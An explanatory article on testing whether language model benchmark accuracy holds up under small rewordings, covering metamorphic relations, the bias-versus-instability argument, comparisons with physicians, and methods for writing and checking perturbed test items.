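# Testing Whether Benchmark Accuracy Survives Small Changes in Wording

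## Benchmark accuracy and metamorphic relations

A language model benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers report a model's accuracy, which is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. People often treat that percentage as a measure of how well the model does arithmetic, recalls medical facts or follows an argument. This assumes that the model would have scored about the same if the questions had been worded slightly differently. Ordinary scoring doesn't test this assumption, because each question usually appears in only one wording.

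To test directly whether benchmark accuracy survives small changes in wording, a tester changes the wording of each question slightly in a controlled way, gives the model both versions, and checks whether the two answers have the expected relation. If the change was a paraphrase, the answers should agree. Software engineers have tested programs this way since 1998, under the name metamorphic testing, and researchers in language processing adopted the method about twenty years later.

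### What goes into a benchmark score

*SSP-Bench* (2026), a paper on generating fresh safety questions, defines static benchmarks as "fixed collections of prompts reused across model generations". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, write such a benchmark as a triple D = (X, Y, S), where X is the set of input prompts, Y is the set of expected outputs, and S is a scoring function that compares the model's output with the expected one. The expected output is a number in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the letter of an option in MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects.

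Suppose there are N items, f(x) is the model's answer to item x, and S returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Then

accuracy = [S(f(x₁), y₁) + S(f(x₂), y₂) + … + S(f(x_N), y_N)] / N

A model that matches the expected answer on 412 of 500 items has an accuracy of 82.4%.

In practice, S is often very simple. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected one, and 40.7% used no other metric. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers usually see just a percentage.

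A benchmark's average score does not show which items the model missed, or why. *Programming with Data* (2026), which treats evaluations like programmers' unit tests, criticizes benchmarks for working as scorecards rather than diagnostic reports. The average may also mix abilities that have little to do with each other, a problem that *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) describes as already well documented.

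The loss that matters most for paired testing concerns wording. Bean and colleagues point out that the items in a benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set that its writers could have used, which includes other phrasings of the same questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives confusing phrasing as an example of an "item-specific error", the term in measurement theory for an error that comes from the question and not from the ability under test. Rerunning the benchmark will not expose such errors, because the phrasing stays the same. Examiners of human candidates seldom repeat a question in several phrasings, but Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark writers do so, because language models are known to react to minor variations in a prompt.

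### The oracle problem and the origin of metamorphic testing

Testing a program requires a way to tell whether its output is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. Often no oracle exists, or the one that exists is impractical to use. This is called the oracle problem. A standard example is a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. It returns a route and its length, but the tester cannot easily confirm that no shorter route exists.

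Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to find faults in a program without knowing the correct output. For example, if roads run in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. A tester can therefore run a route-finding program a second time with the start and destination swapped. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault. A second test splits the returned route at some point and checks that the shortest distances for the two parts add up to the original total.

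Another of their examples is closer to a benchmark. A program looks up a key in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and should return its position. Asked for 25, it correctly returns 6, but a bug makes it skip an entry each time it moves to the upper half of the list. Chen and colleagues use the correct result to derive new tests, which check that the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40, are at positions 5 and 7. The program finds neither, which reveals the fault that the first test missed. The name "metamorphic" refers to this way of evolving new test cases from old ones. The term "metamorphic relation" came later; the 1998 report refers only to new test cases and their expected results.

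Metamorphic testing took a long time to reach language processing. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched the literature from 1998 to mid-2024 and found no application to language processing before 2018, although they excluded papers that test only for fairness or bias. They catalogued 191 relations, and the 36 they ran on three models failed 18% of the time on average. Machine translation was among the first uses, in work by Sun and Zhou in 2018. Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022) include that work in their review of the field in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*.

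*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method and software tool that takes two of its three test types from metamorphic testing. One test swapped place names in tweets addressed to airlines, a change that should not affect a tweet's sentiment. Five sentiment classifiers, three of them commercial, failed this test at rates between 6.4% and 20.8%. Because the test needs no labels, it could use unlabeled tweets.

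Large language models make the oracle problem worse because many of the tasks they perform have no single right answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, names question answering, code synthesis and dialogue as tasks where several outputs may be acceptable. Even a benchmark with an answer key has this problem, because the key covers only the items that someone has written and labelled. A tester who rewords an item needs a reason to think that the old answer still applies, and a metamorphic relation is a way of stating that reason exactly.

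### The definition, worked twice

Let f be the program or model under test, and let x₁, …, xₙ be two or more inputs. A metamorphic relation is an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

A metamorphic relation requires that whenever the inputs satisfy the input relation Rᵢ, the outputs satisfy the output relation Rₒ. A violation is a group of inputs that satisfies Rᵢ but whose outputs do not satisfy Rₒ. If the inputs do not satisfy Rᵢ, the outputs don't have to satisfy Rₒ, and the tester should discard the group. Such groups are easy to miss when testing with language, because a supposed paraphrase can subtly change a question's meaning and lead the tester to report a violation that is not the model's fault.

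The square function, f(x) = x², is the simplest case. The input relation is x₂ = −x₁ and the output relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂). A tester gives the program 13.7 and then −13.7. If it returns 187.69 and −187.69, the tester knows it has a fault without working out the square of 13.7. If it returns the same number twice, it may still be faulty, because a program that returned zero for every input would also pass. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition of correctness.

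Now take a language task. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Suppose the premise is "A woman is carrying a violin case through the station" and the hypothesis is "The woman is on her way to a concert". The right answer is neutral, since she might be going home. The tester then paraphrases the premise as "A woman walks through the station with a violin case in her hand" and leaves the hypothesis alone. In the notation above:

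- Rᵢ: x₂ is x₁ with its premise paraphrased.
- Rₒ: f(x₁) = f(x₂).

If the model answers "neutral" to the first version and "entailment" to the second, it has violated the relation. Cho and colleagues observed this switch in a version of GPT-4 on a paraphrased pair of their own.

The source item has the original benchmark wording, and the perturbed item differs from it by a small, controlled change. Software engineers call these source inputs and follow-up inputs. Most tests of language models use one of each, so n = 2, but the definition allows more. Manino and colleagues, for example, used a relation with four inputs. They took pairs of film reviews, noted which review in each pair a sentiment model had scored as more positive, added the same neutral sentence to both, and required the order to stay the same.

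### Equivalence, difference and direction

Metamorphic relations differ in what they require of the outputs. An equivalence relation requires the same answer to both items. For example, "What is the capital of Chile?" and "Which city is Chile's capital?" must both get the answer "Santiago". Equivalence relations are the most common kind in Cho and colleagues' catalogue. The tester can compare multiple-choice letters directly, but must compare free-text answers by meaning. This requires a similarity measure and a threshold, which introduce errors of their own.

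A difference relation requires the answer to change. "Did the Titanic sink before the First World War?" and "Did the Titanic sink after the First World War?" must get opposite answers, because the ship sank in 1912, before the war began. With yes-or-no questions, a model that gets the first one right can satisfy the relation only by getting the second one right too. With four options the requirement is much weaker, because after a correct first answer the model can choose any of the other three options, two of them wrong, and still satisfy it.

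A directional relation requires the output to shift in a given direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Ribeiro and colleagues added "You are lame." to the end of tweets addressed to an airline and expected the predicted sentiment not to become more positive. They counted a failure only if the score rose by more than 0.1. Such a relation needs an ordered output, such as a score or a quantity, so it has little use on a test whose only outputs are the letters A to D.

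The relation to test for a given change of wording can depend on the form of the output. Zheng and colleagues illustrate equivalence with "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which is reasonable if the model can only answer positive, neutral or negative. If it returns a score, one would expect "excellent" to score higher. Cho and colleagues make this point about "great" and "superb".

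### Changing the question and changing the instruction

Besides the question, a model's input usually includes an instruction ("Answer with one letter only") and sometimes worked examples. Cho and colleagues therefore treat an input as a pair ⟨i, p⟩, where i is the text that the task is about and p is the prompt that specifies what the model should do with it. Their transformations change only i. In the violin example, i is the premise and hypothesis, and p is the request to choose among three labels. In a multiple-choice question, the answer options are part of i.

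There are good reasons to test changes to the question separately from changes to the instruction. If a tester rewords both at once and the answer changes, the result doesn't show which change was responsible. A change in the required output format could be responsible, since Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require specific formats, which can be difficult for a model in their own right. The number of rewordings tested also differs. Rewording five hundred questions produces five hundred separate rewordings, whereas putting one new instruction in front of them produces a single rewording that affects every item. Some writers group these changes together. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, list paraphrasing, formatting variation and prompt restructuring together as superficial changes, so a reader comparing two results on "sensitivity to wording" first needs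 to know what each tester changed.

### Consistency and correctness

A label tests whether an answer is correct, while a metamorphic relation tests whether two answers are consistent with each other. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) makes this distinction when describing CheckList, whose relational tests compare a pair of outputs without checking whether either is right.

A model can pass either kind of test and fail the other. *LGMT* (2026), a paper on testing logical reasoning, gives an example in which a model matched the label but failed the metamorphic test. Asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises, the model answered "Unknown", which matched the label. When one premise was replaced with a logically equivalent one (as "all birds can fly" is equivalent to "whatever cannot fly is not a bird"), the model answered "No". Ordinary scoring would have marked the first answer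 correct without testing the second wording.

A model can also satisfy metamorphic relations and still be inaccurate. One that answered "neutral" to every inference question would satisfy every equivalence relation but get most answers wrong on a balanced test. Manino and colleagues found a milder case in their film-review experiment. Among the reviews they print, some produced violations in over a quarter of their pairs and others produced none, and the model had misclassified both kinds. One review with no violations praised a director as "surprisingly brilliant", but the model had marked it negative. Manino and colleagues advise testing both accuracy and metamorphic relations.

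A violation also does not show which of the two answers is wrong. In *LLMORPH*, a paper on their testing tool, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe a test in which GPT-4o was given a passage stating that the area in which a glacier forms is a cirque, and was asked which features glaciers form. It had to use the passage alone and write "unknown" if the answer was not there. GPT-4o first wrote "unknown", but wrote "cirque" after the tool inserted some random spaces. No label is needed to see that these answers are inconsistent, but the authors had to read the passage and make a judgement to decide that "unknown" was right. A geologist might dispute their explanation, since glaciers do carve cirques.

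Benchmark items come with labels, so a tester who builds pairs from them can both mark each answer against its label and compare the two answers with each other. Marking the perturbed item requires a label for it too. Under an equivalence relation, the original label still applies, provided the rewording has kept the meaning. Under a difference relation, the label for a yes-or-no question reverses. If a question has more than two options, the difference relation doesn't determine which new answer is correct, so someone has to write the label by hand.

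## The argument that one accuracy score overstates competence

A common complaint about benchmark scores is that they make models look more capable than they are, because a model that answers a question in the benchmark's words may fail when someone asks it differently. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A benchmark puts each question to the model in only one wording.
2. A model is competent to answer a question only if it can answer it in any wording that keeps the meaning.
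3. A model can answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.
4. Therefore a model's accuracy on a benchmark can exceed the share of the questions that it is competent to answer.

The first premise holds for most benchmarks, and their phrasings are not a random selection. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that the same people or software write all the items, so the phrasings tend to resemble each other.

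*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) offers a reason to accept the second premise. If fluent speakers do a task by drawing on certain properties of language, only those properties should affect how well they do it. Someone who knows the capital of Chile can name it whether the question begins with "What" or "Which city".

On the third premise, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that only a minority of models consistently chose the same answer across all paraphrases of a question. Shortcuts are one possible cause. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) gives the example of a model that has learned to predict that one sentence entails another when the two share words. Such a model is right as long as the benchmark's wording contains this overlap, but a paraphrase can remove it.

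The conclusion is only that accuracy *can* exceed competence. Critics need measurements to show that it does for a given model and benchmark, and they often conflate two claims that require different measurements.

### Bias and instability

The first claim, bias, is that the original wording is easier for the model than equivalent wordings, so average accuracy falls when someone rewords the questions. The second claim, instability, is that rewording changes which questions the model answers correctly, even though average accuracy stays the same.

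Suppose three models take a ten-question test in its original wording and in two rewordings with the same meaning. All three answer questions 1 to 8 correctly in the original wording and miss the other two, so each scores 80%.

| Model | Correct in original wording | Correct in rewording 1 | Correct in rewording 2 | Correct in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–8 | 1–6 | 1–6 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 1–8 | 3–10 | 1–4 and 7–10 | 4 of 10 |
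| C | 1–8 | 1–8 | 1–8 | 8 of 10 |

Model A shows bias without instability, since its accuracy falls to 60% because it loses the same two questions in both rewordings and nothing else changes. Model B scores 80% every time but answers a different set of eight questions correctly, so it is unstable but not biased. A tester who compared only the averages would see no problem with B, although it has fewer questions than A that it answers correctly under every wording.

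Jo and Wilson have a formula that helps to keep the two apart:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the model's result on question i, θᵢ is its capability on that question, s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by the phrasing xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. Jo and Wilson assume that s averages to zero over all the natural phrasings of a question. A benchmark uses only one phrasing of each question, so its shifts may not cancel. Bias means the average of s over the benchmark's own phrasings is above zero. Instability means s varies between phrasings of the same question but is not higher on average for the benchmark's own.

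Whether instability supports the conclusion depends on what "competent" means. Jo and Wilson treat capability as an average over phrasings. By that definition B's 80% is accurate, and only bias can make a score systematically too high. The second premise sets a stricter standard, a correct answer in every wording, and by that standard B's score is twice what it should be. A drawback of the stricter standard is that adding wordings can lower the number of questions that count as correct but never raise it, so a model tends to look less competent as more wordings are tested.

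To show bias, a tester compares average accuracy on the source items with average accuracy on several sets of rewordings. The tester must also show that the rewordings are no harder than the originals, because a clumsy paraphrase can lower accuracy even if the original wording gave the models no advantage. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), five of seven models were most accurate on the unaltered prompts. Bias could explain that pattern, for instance if the models had memorised the benchmark, but so could changes that made the prompts harder to read.

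To show instability, a tester needs results for each question and repeated runs on the unchanged questions. The repeated runs are needed because many models generate text partly at random and may change an answer even when the wording stays the same.

In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) measured this kind of variation with 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. Their measure, P_C, is the probability that a model gets two phrasings of the same problem both right or both wrong. It is the average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over all the problems, where θ is the share of a problem's phrasings that the model answers correctly.

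They illustrate it with imaginary models that all have an accuracy of 80%. A model that is right on every phrasing of 80% of the problems, and wrong on every phrasing of the rest, has a P_C of 1. A model that is right on four out of five phrasings of every problem has a P_C of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The first model's correctness varies only between problems, which may differ in difficulty, while the second's varies only with the phrasing. P_C treats every phrasing of a problem alike, so it can't show whether the benchmark's own phrasing was the easiest.

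### Benchmarks as rankings

Some researchers reply that benchmarks exist to rank models, and that a ranking can be right even if every accuracy figure is too high. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends rankings in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, though Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces him as someone who considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

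Hardt's evidence comes mostly from image classification. Models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of images in ten classes. *ImageNot* (2024) introduces a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but differs from it in almost everything else, and reports that rankings were "surprisingly stable" when the models were trained on it from scratch. But accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

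Someone who gives this reply, defending a benchmark as a ranking, can't also cite a score of 80% as the share of such questions a model can answer. Yet people do use scores that way. Hardt himself mentions technology executives who recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders.

Rankings are also safe from bias only if the bias affects the models to a similar degree. If a model D is added to the example above and answers questions 1 to 7 correctly in every wording, it ranks below A on the original test but above A on both rewordings. In *Brittlebench* (2026), average rank correlations between original and perturbed prompts ran from about 0.63 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order, so some changes to prompts alter the rankings of language models much more than others do.

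Hardt doesn't claim that the stability he found for image models extends to today's language models. Adding a few weak models to a benchmark that combines many tasks into one ranking can change the order of the leading models. Language models also train on text from the web, and a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material that resembles the test. To correct for this, Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

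Jo and Wilson discuss the related view that benchmarks are engineering tools for making quick improvements and don't need a theory of what they measure. They accept such uses, but point out that anyone who relies on a score has already assumed that some kinds of variation are noise. That assumption may do little harm when a developer is choosing between two versions of a model, but it matters more when someone else uses the score to claim that the model understands medicine.

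### People and reworded questions

People aren't perfectly consistent either. Taken literally, the second premise implies that a doctor is incompetent if they give different advice when a patient describes the same symptoms more nervously. How much this weakens the argument depends on how well people do on the same altered items.

In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021), five native English speakers and five native Korean speakers each answered 30 items and altered versions of the same items. On five English tasks, their accuracy ranged from about 59% to 86%, but their answers to the two versions agreed about 92% to 100% of the time, so people who got an item wrong usually gave the same wrong answer again. The study was small, however, and some participants may have remembered their first answers.

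Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared ten physicians with five language models. They used GPT-4o to rewrite descriptions of patients by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more emotional, or making the patient sound less certain. Physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether to order something such as a test or a referral. Three physicians read each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The answer most physicians gave to the original version counted as correct.

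Changing or removing the patient's gender lowered physician accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any question. Tone seemed to matter more. Averaged over the three questions, physician accuracy fell from 90.5% on the original cases to 83.6% on the emotional rewrites, and GPT-4o's fell from 91.7% to 79.9%. Tone explains only part of either drop, because the tone rewrites came from only two of the four sources of cases, and the physicians and GPT-4o both found cases from those sources harder even in the original wording. The marking probably also exaggerates the physicians' drop, because each physician's vote on an original case helped decide which answer was correct. The model MedGemma-27B lost only about 4 points on the emotional rewrites, fewer than the physicians, but its accuracy on the original cases was just 74.2%.

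Because a rewrite might have changed the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. On these cases the models lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average, and the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' figure means little because the researchers chose cases where the physicians' answers were stable, and GPT-4o would have looked just as steady if they had chosen cases where its answers were stable.

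The number of cases they left out is more informative. The physicians' majority answer changed in roughly 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. Different physicians read each version, so some of these changes probably reflect disagreement between doctors rather than the wording. The study can't show how often a single doctor would change her mind.

In one published case, a patient with stomach pain guessed that a spicy lunch was to blame. When the rewrite added hedges such as "possibly", all five models switched to recommending a test or another medical resource, while the physicians still saw no need for one. One could object that a less certain patient gives a doctor less reason to blame the lunch. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged verdict from physicians doesn't prove that two versions are clinically equivalent.

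The human results count against the second premise if it is taken literally, because almost nobody could meet that standard. A more reasonable standard is that a model should be about as consistent across wordings as competent people are. Several models in the medical study fell short of that. But human inconsistency does not make the original score a better measure of competence, because if people also do worse on reworded questions, an exam in one wording overstates their ability too.

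### Performance and competence

Since Noam Chomsky's work in 1965, linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with that ability on a particular occasion. Performance can overstate or understate competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. They observe that language model researchers worry almost exclusively about the first kind. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a similar double standard in tests of grammar, where researchers may excuse human errors as lapses in performance but expect near-perfect accuracy from models.

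A model that fails a reworded question may therefore still have the ability the question was meant to test. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), the failure shows that the model lacks the ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. Srikanth and colleagues compare the problem to testing a child's arithmetic with a word problem. A child who gets it wrong may be unable to add 7 and 7, or may have misunderstood the story.

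Some evidence suggests that models have abilities their answers don't show. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a base model, trained only to continue text, may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format yet assign a higher probability to the right completion. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes measuring a model's competence by such probabilities and its performance by its answers to prompts. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) found that models did better on measures of underlying linguistic ability than on tasks that required them to use it. Training the models to follow instructions improved their task performance but barely changed their measured underlying ability. These results mostly concern grammar and word meaning, so they make a similar gap plausible on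 benchmark questions but don't show how large it would be.

Anyone who uses the distinction to excuse a model's wrong answers to reworded questions must also accept that right answers to the original questions don't prove that the model has the ability being tested. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites a complaint by Harding and Sharadin that evaluations of models often ignore the distinction and take good benchmark results as sufficient for competence. Excusing a failure also requires a specific explanation of it. For the model that judges entailment by shared words, that method explains both its success on the original wording and its failure on a paraphrase, without assuming that it understands either sentence.

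For many practical purposes, the argument does not need the word "competence". Users ask the same question in many different wordings, and a benchmark's accuracy can exceed the accuracy they get. An ability that a model fails to use does not help a patient who receives the wrong advice. This version of the argument requires evidence, from rewordings that resemble what users write, that the benchmark score is biased upward. Instability alone would not make users' average accuracy lower than the benchmark's, although two patients with the same symptoms might still receive different advice.

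## Choosing relations and writing perturbed items

Before running a model, a tester has to decide which metamorphic relations to test and how to produce the perturbed items. A mistake in either decision leads to false alarms, which are reported violations not caused by a fault in the model.

### Relations that hold for the task

A relation is usable only if it is true for the task. Replacing "great" with "superb" may raise a film review's sentiment score, but it shouldn't change the answer to a question about who directed a great film. Cho and colleagues give "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" as a pair that must get the same answer. Even this pair is slightly doubtful, because "highest" could also mean the building at the greatest elevation.

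Testers can look for candidate relations in the catalogue of 191 that Cho, Ruberto and Terragni compiled from 44 papers. The online version, *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*, sorts them into 24 tasks. Sentiment analysis has the most (32), followed by question answering without a supporting text (25) and translation (24). These counts don't show how thoroughly researchers have tested each task, because 20 of the 32 sentiment relations come from a single paper.

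Difference relations are the second most common kind in the catalogue, after equivalence relations. Typical entries misspell a word, substitute a synonym, add an irrelevant sentence, or translate the text into another language and back. Many entries overlap. For example, one substitutes synonyms for any words, another only for nouns, and a third only for words in the premise of an inference problem.

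Only one of the eight relations for multiple-choice questions (adding a negation) requires a different answer, compared with four of the seven for yes-or-no questions.

A tester should try the catalogue's relations on the benchmark's own items before using them. For yes-or-no questions, one entry requires the answer to change when the tense changes. But the answer to both "Is Santiago the capital of Chile?" and "Was Santiago the capital of Chile?" is yes. For sentiment analysis, the catalogue instead requires the result to stay the same when the tense changes.

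With so many candidates, a tester may want to choose the relations that produce the most violations. Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) automated this choice in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*. Their search algorithms look for groups of relations that make a model change its answers as often as possible while requiring it to process as little text as possible. They also combine perturbations, for example by deleting one character and swapping two others in the same sentence.

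This is a good way to find faults in a model on a limited budget, but a bad way to measure how much a benchmark score depends on wording, because it selects the changes that the model handles worst. Combined perturbations also make it harder to tell which change caused a violation. For measurement, it is better to choose changes that resemble what users write, and to settle the list before seeing any answers.

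### Relations over several source items

Most relations change one source item at a time. Manino and colleagues designed three kinds of relation that compare several source items, so the same dataset yields many more tests.

The first kind tests what they call systematicity, meaning that a model should treat related inputs in related ways. One example is their film-review test, in which adding the same sentence to two reviews must not change which one scores as more positive. A dataset of k reviews gives about k² pairs, so their 10,605 reviews produced over 112 million. This total counts each pair in both orders, and each review appears in about 21,000 pairs, so the tests are far from independent.

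The model violated the relation in 4.5% of pairs with "Here is my review:" added at the start, and in 10% with "My friends were happy, though." added at the end. Both additions were treated as neutral, but the second arguably isn't. After a favourable review, "though" suggests that the writer was less happy than the friends.

The second kind tests compositionality, or whether a model builds its answer from judgements about the parts of a sentence. For example, "There was no fruit" entails "There was no apple" because "fruit" is the more general word. Manino and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal values of an inference model to estimate how strongly the model represented one word as more general than another, so the test requires access to those values. A stronger signal should go with a higher entailment score in sentences like "There was no fruit", but with a lower score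 in sentences like "Some roses bloom in spring", where the version with the more specific word entails the version with the more general one. They combined 292 word pairs with 211 sentence templates to make about 9 million tests. The model violated 41% of them, while guessing would violate about half.

The third kind tests transitivity. If a model labels A and B as synonyms, and B and C as synonyms, it must also label A and C as synonyms. A model for classifying word relations violated this in 61% to 81% of cases, depending on the language.

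That result is hard to interpret because synonymy isn't reliably transitive. "Shut" is a synonym of "close", and "close" of "near", but "shut" doesn't mean "near". Manino and colleagues also drew the words at random and kept the triples in which the model had called the first two pairs synonyms. Random words are seldom synonyms, so many of those judgements were probably wrong.

Transitivity works better for comparisons of size. If a model answers that the Nile is longer than the Danube and the Danube is longer than the Thames, then to be consistent it must also answer that the Nile is longer than the Thames. Few benchmarks contain such trios, so the tester would usually have to write the missing questions. Making more combinations does not increase the number of source items.

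### Writing items by hand

The best-known hand-written perturbations for language tests are the contrast sets that Gardner, Basmova and colleagues described in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). They took test items from ten existing datasets, including film reviews, reading comprehension and grammatical analysis, and made small changes to them, usually ones that changed the correct answer. The altered versions of an item form its contrast set.

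*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) gives the example of a question that asks which plant genus has more species, Marsilea or Brabejum. The answer is Marsilea, but replacing "more" with "less" changes it to Brabejum. A model that had only learned to associate "Marsilea" with "more" would get the first question right and could easily miss the second.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's authors write its contrast set. The authors first list the features of language that the dataset is meant to test, then sample items from the test set and change them according to the list. In a dataset about the order of events, for example, one edit changed "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked as a NASA astronaut", which reversed the order of two events.

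For many of the datasets, producing roughly 1,000 items took about a person-week, or two and a half minutes per item in a 40-hour week, although the effort varied greatly. The leading models of the time scored lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

Those models are long out of date, and the drop doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone. Most of the altered items had new correct answers. For DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic and counting, one strategy was to add reasoning steps. Some altered questions were therefore harder than the originals, so a model could do worse on them even if wording changes never affected it.

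The main advantage of writing items by hand is control over meaning. An expert can see that a one-word change has reversed the answer, or that a supposed paraphrase has left something out. Gardner and colleagues thought programs would struggle to write items with new answers, because a program would usually need to be able to do the task already. Language models can now do many of these tasks, but if a model also supplies the new answer, the label is only as reliable as that model.

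*Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) points out that anyone who edits a factual question with no accompanying passage must make sure the new answer is correct. For example, someone who changes "Who won the 1998 World Cup?" to ask about 1994 has to look up the 1994 winner.

Writing items by hand also has drawbacks. Many handwritten test sets have far fewer than 1,000 items, so their results have a wide margin of error. *Test It Before You Trust It*, for example, started from 50 chat messages and 50 questions.

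Writers' habits can also leave patterns in the items. In the inference dataset SNLI, as Gardner and colleagues mention, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples of entailment. A model can exploit such a pattern without understanding the sentences. One person who writes every perturbed item may leave patterns too, for example by always negating a sentence with "not". Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's authors write the items. They know the task well, but they may repeat habits that shaped the original questions.

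The most serious problem arises when writers choose items after seeing a model fail. Suppose a model fails on 5% of valid rewordings, and failures on different rewordings of a question are independent. A tester who writes one valid rewording per question will find violations on about 5% of the questions. If the tester instead tries ten valid rewordings of each question and keeps one that fails whenever there is one, the rate for the same model rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

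For a related reason, Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing: items written around one model's mistakes reflect that model's quirks. They allow writers to try a model on a few early examples to learn which features of language deserve attention, but not while writing the test items. They also acknowledge that contrast sets written long after a dataset's release, as theirs were, may be biased by existing models.

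### Writing items by rule or with a language model

Programs can produce far more items than people can. The simplest way is to write a rule, such as replacing a letter with one beside it on the keyboard. These items take little effort to make and are easy to reproduce, but the rule can change their meaning because it operates only on letters. The rule that turns "capital" into "capitsl" can also turn "cat" into "car", which is a different word.

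Cho and colleagues used rules for 15 of the 36 relations they tested. For the other 21, which included paraphrasing and adding negations, they gave a language model an instruction and a few examples. A language model can take context into account and usually writes grammatical sentences, but it can still change an item too much. When Cho and colleagues instructed theirs to misspell a word, it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?". If a model fails on the second version, the cause may be a word that many people wouldn't recognise either. Language models are also slower than rules, though still much faster than people. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, needed about 0.22 seconds per item with rules and 4.71 seconds with a language model, or about an hour and twenty minutes for 1,000 model-written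 items.

Using the same language model to write the perturbed items and take the test may bias the results, because a model may do better on its own phrasing than on anyone else's. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to write items and also included it among the three models they tested, which they acknowledge may have biased their results. Their tool LLMORPH uses the model under test to write the perturbed items by default, so it is safer to choose a different one.

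Faulty perturbations were the most common cause of false alarms in Cho and colleagues' hand audit. Repeating the test doesn't remove these false alarms, because a model that correctly responds to a changed meaning will tend to do so every time. Of the false alarms with this cause, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine failures. The tester therefore has to check the perturbed items.

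### Checking machine-written items

Suppose a tester wants to paraphrase 500 benchmark questions. The tester first uses a language model that isn't under test to write several candidates for each question. The tester should tell the model to keep names, numbers and answer options unchanged. A simple program can then discard any candidate that changes them.

The second step is to filter the candidates by word overlap. One common measure divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words that appear in either:

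overlap = words in both / words in either

The questions "What is the capital of Chile?" and "Which city is Chile's capital?" share three of their eight distinct words, an overlap of 0.38, if "Chile's" is counted as "Chile". An overlap of 1 means that the candidate uses the same words as the source item, so it is probably a copy. An overlap near 0 suggests that the model has written a new question.

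Word overlap measures the size of a change but is a poor guide to whether the meaning changed. "What is the capital of China?" and the question about Chile share five of their seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.71, which is much higher than the valid paraphrase's. A tester who kept only the candidates with the highest overlap would keep the China question and reject the paraphrase. For typos, counting changed characters works better, because word overlap treats a word with one wrong letter as a different word.

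The third step is to test entailment in both directions. The tester gives a natural language inference model the source item as premise and the perturbed item as hypothesis, and then swaps them. Both directions are necessary because a text entails a version of itself with details removed. "A woman is carrying a violin case through the station" entails "A woman is in the station", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. Chen and Besenk take the lower of the two probabilities as the score for the pair:

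score(x, x′) = min[P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x)]

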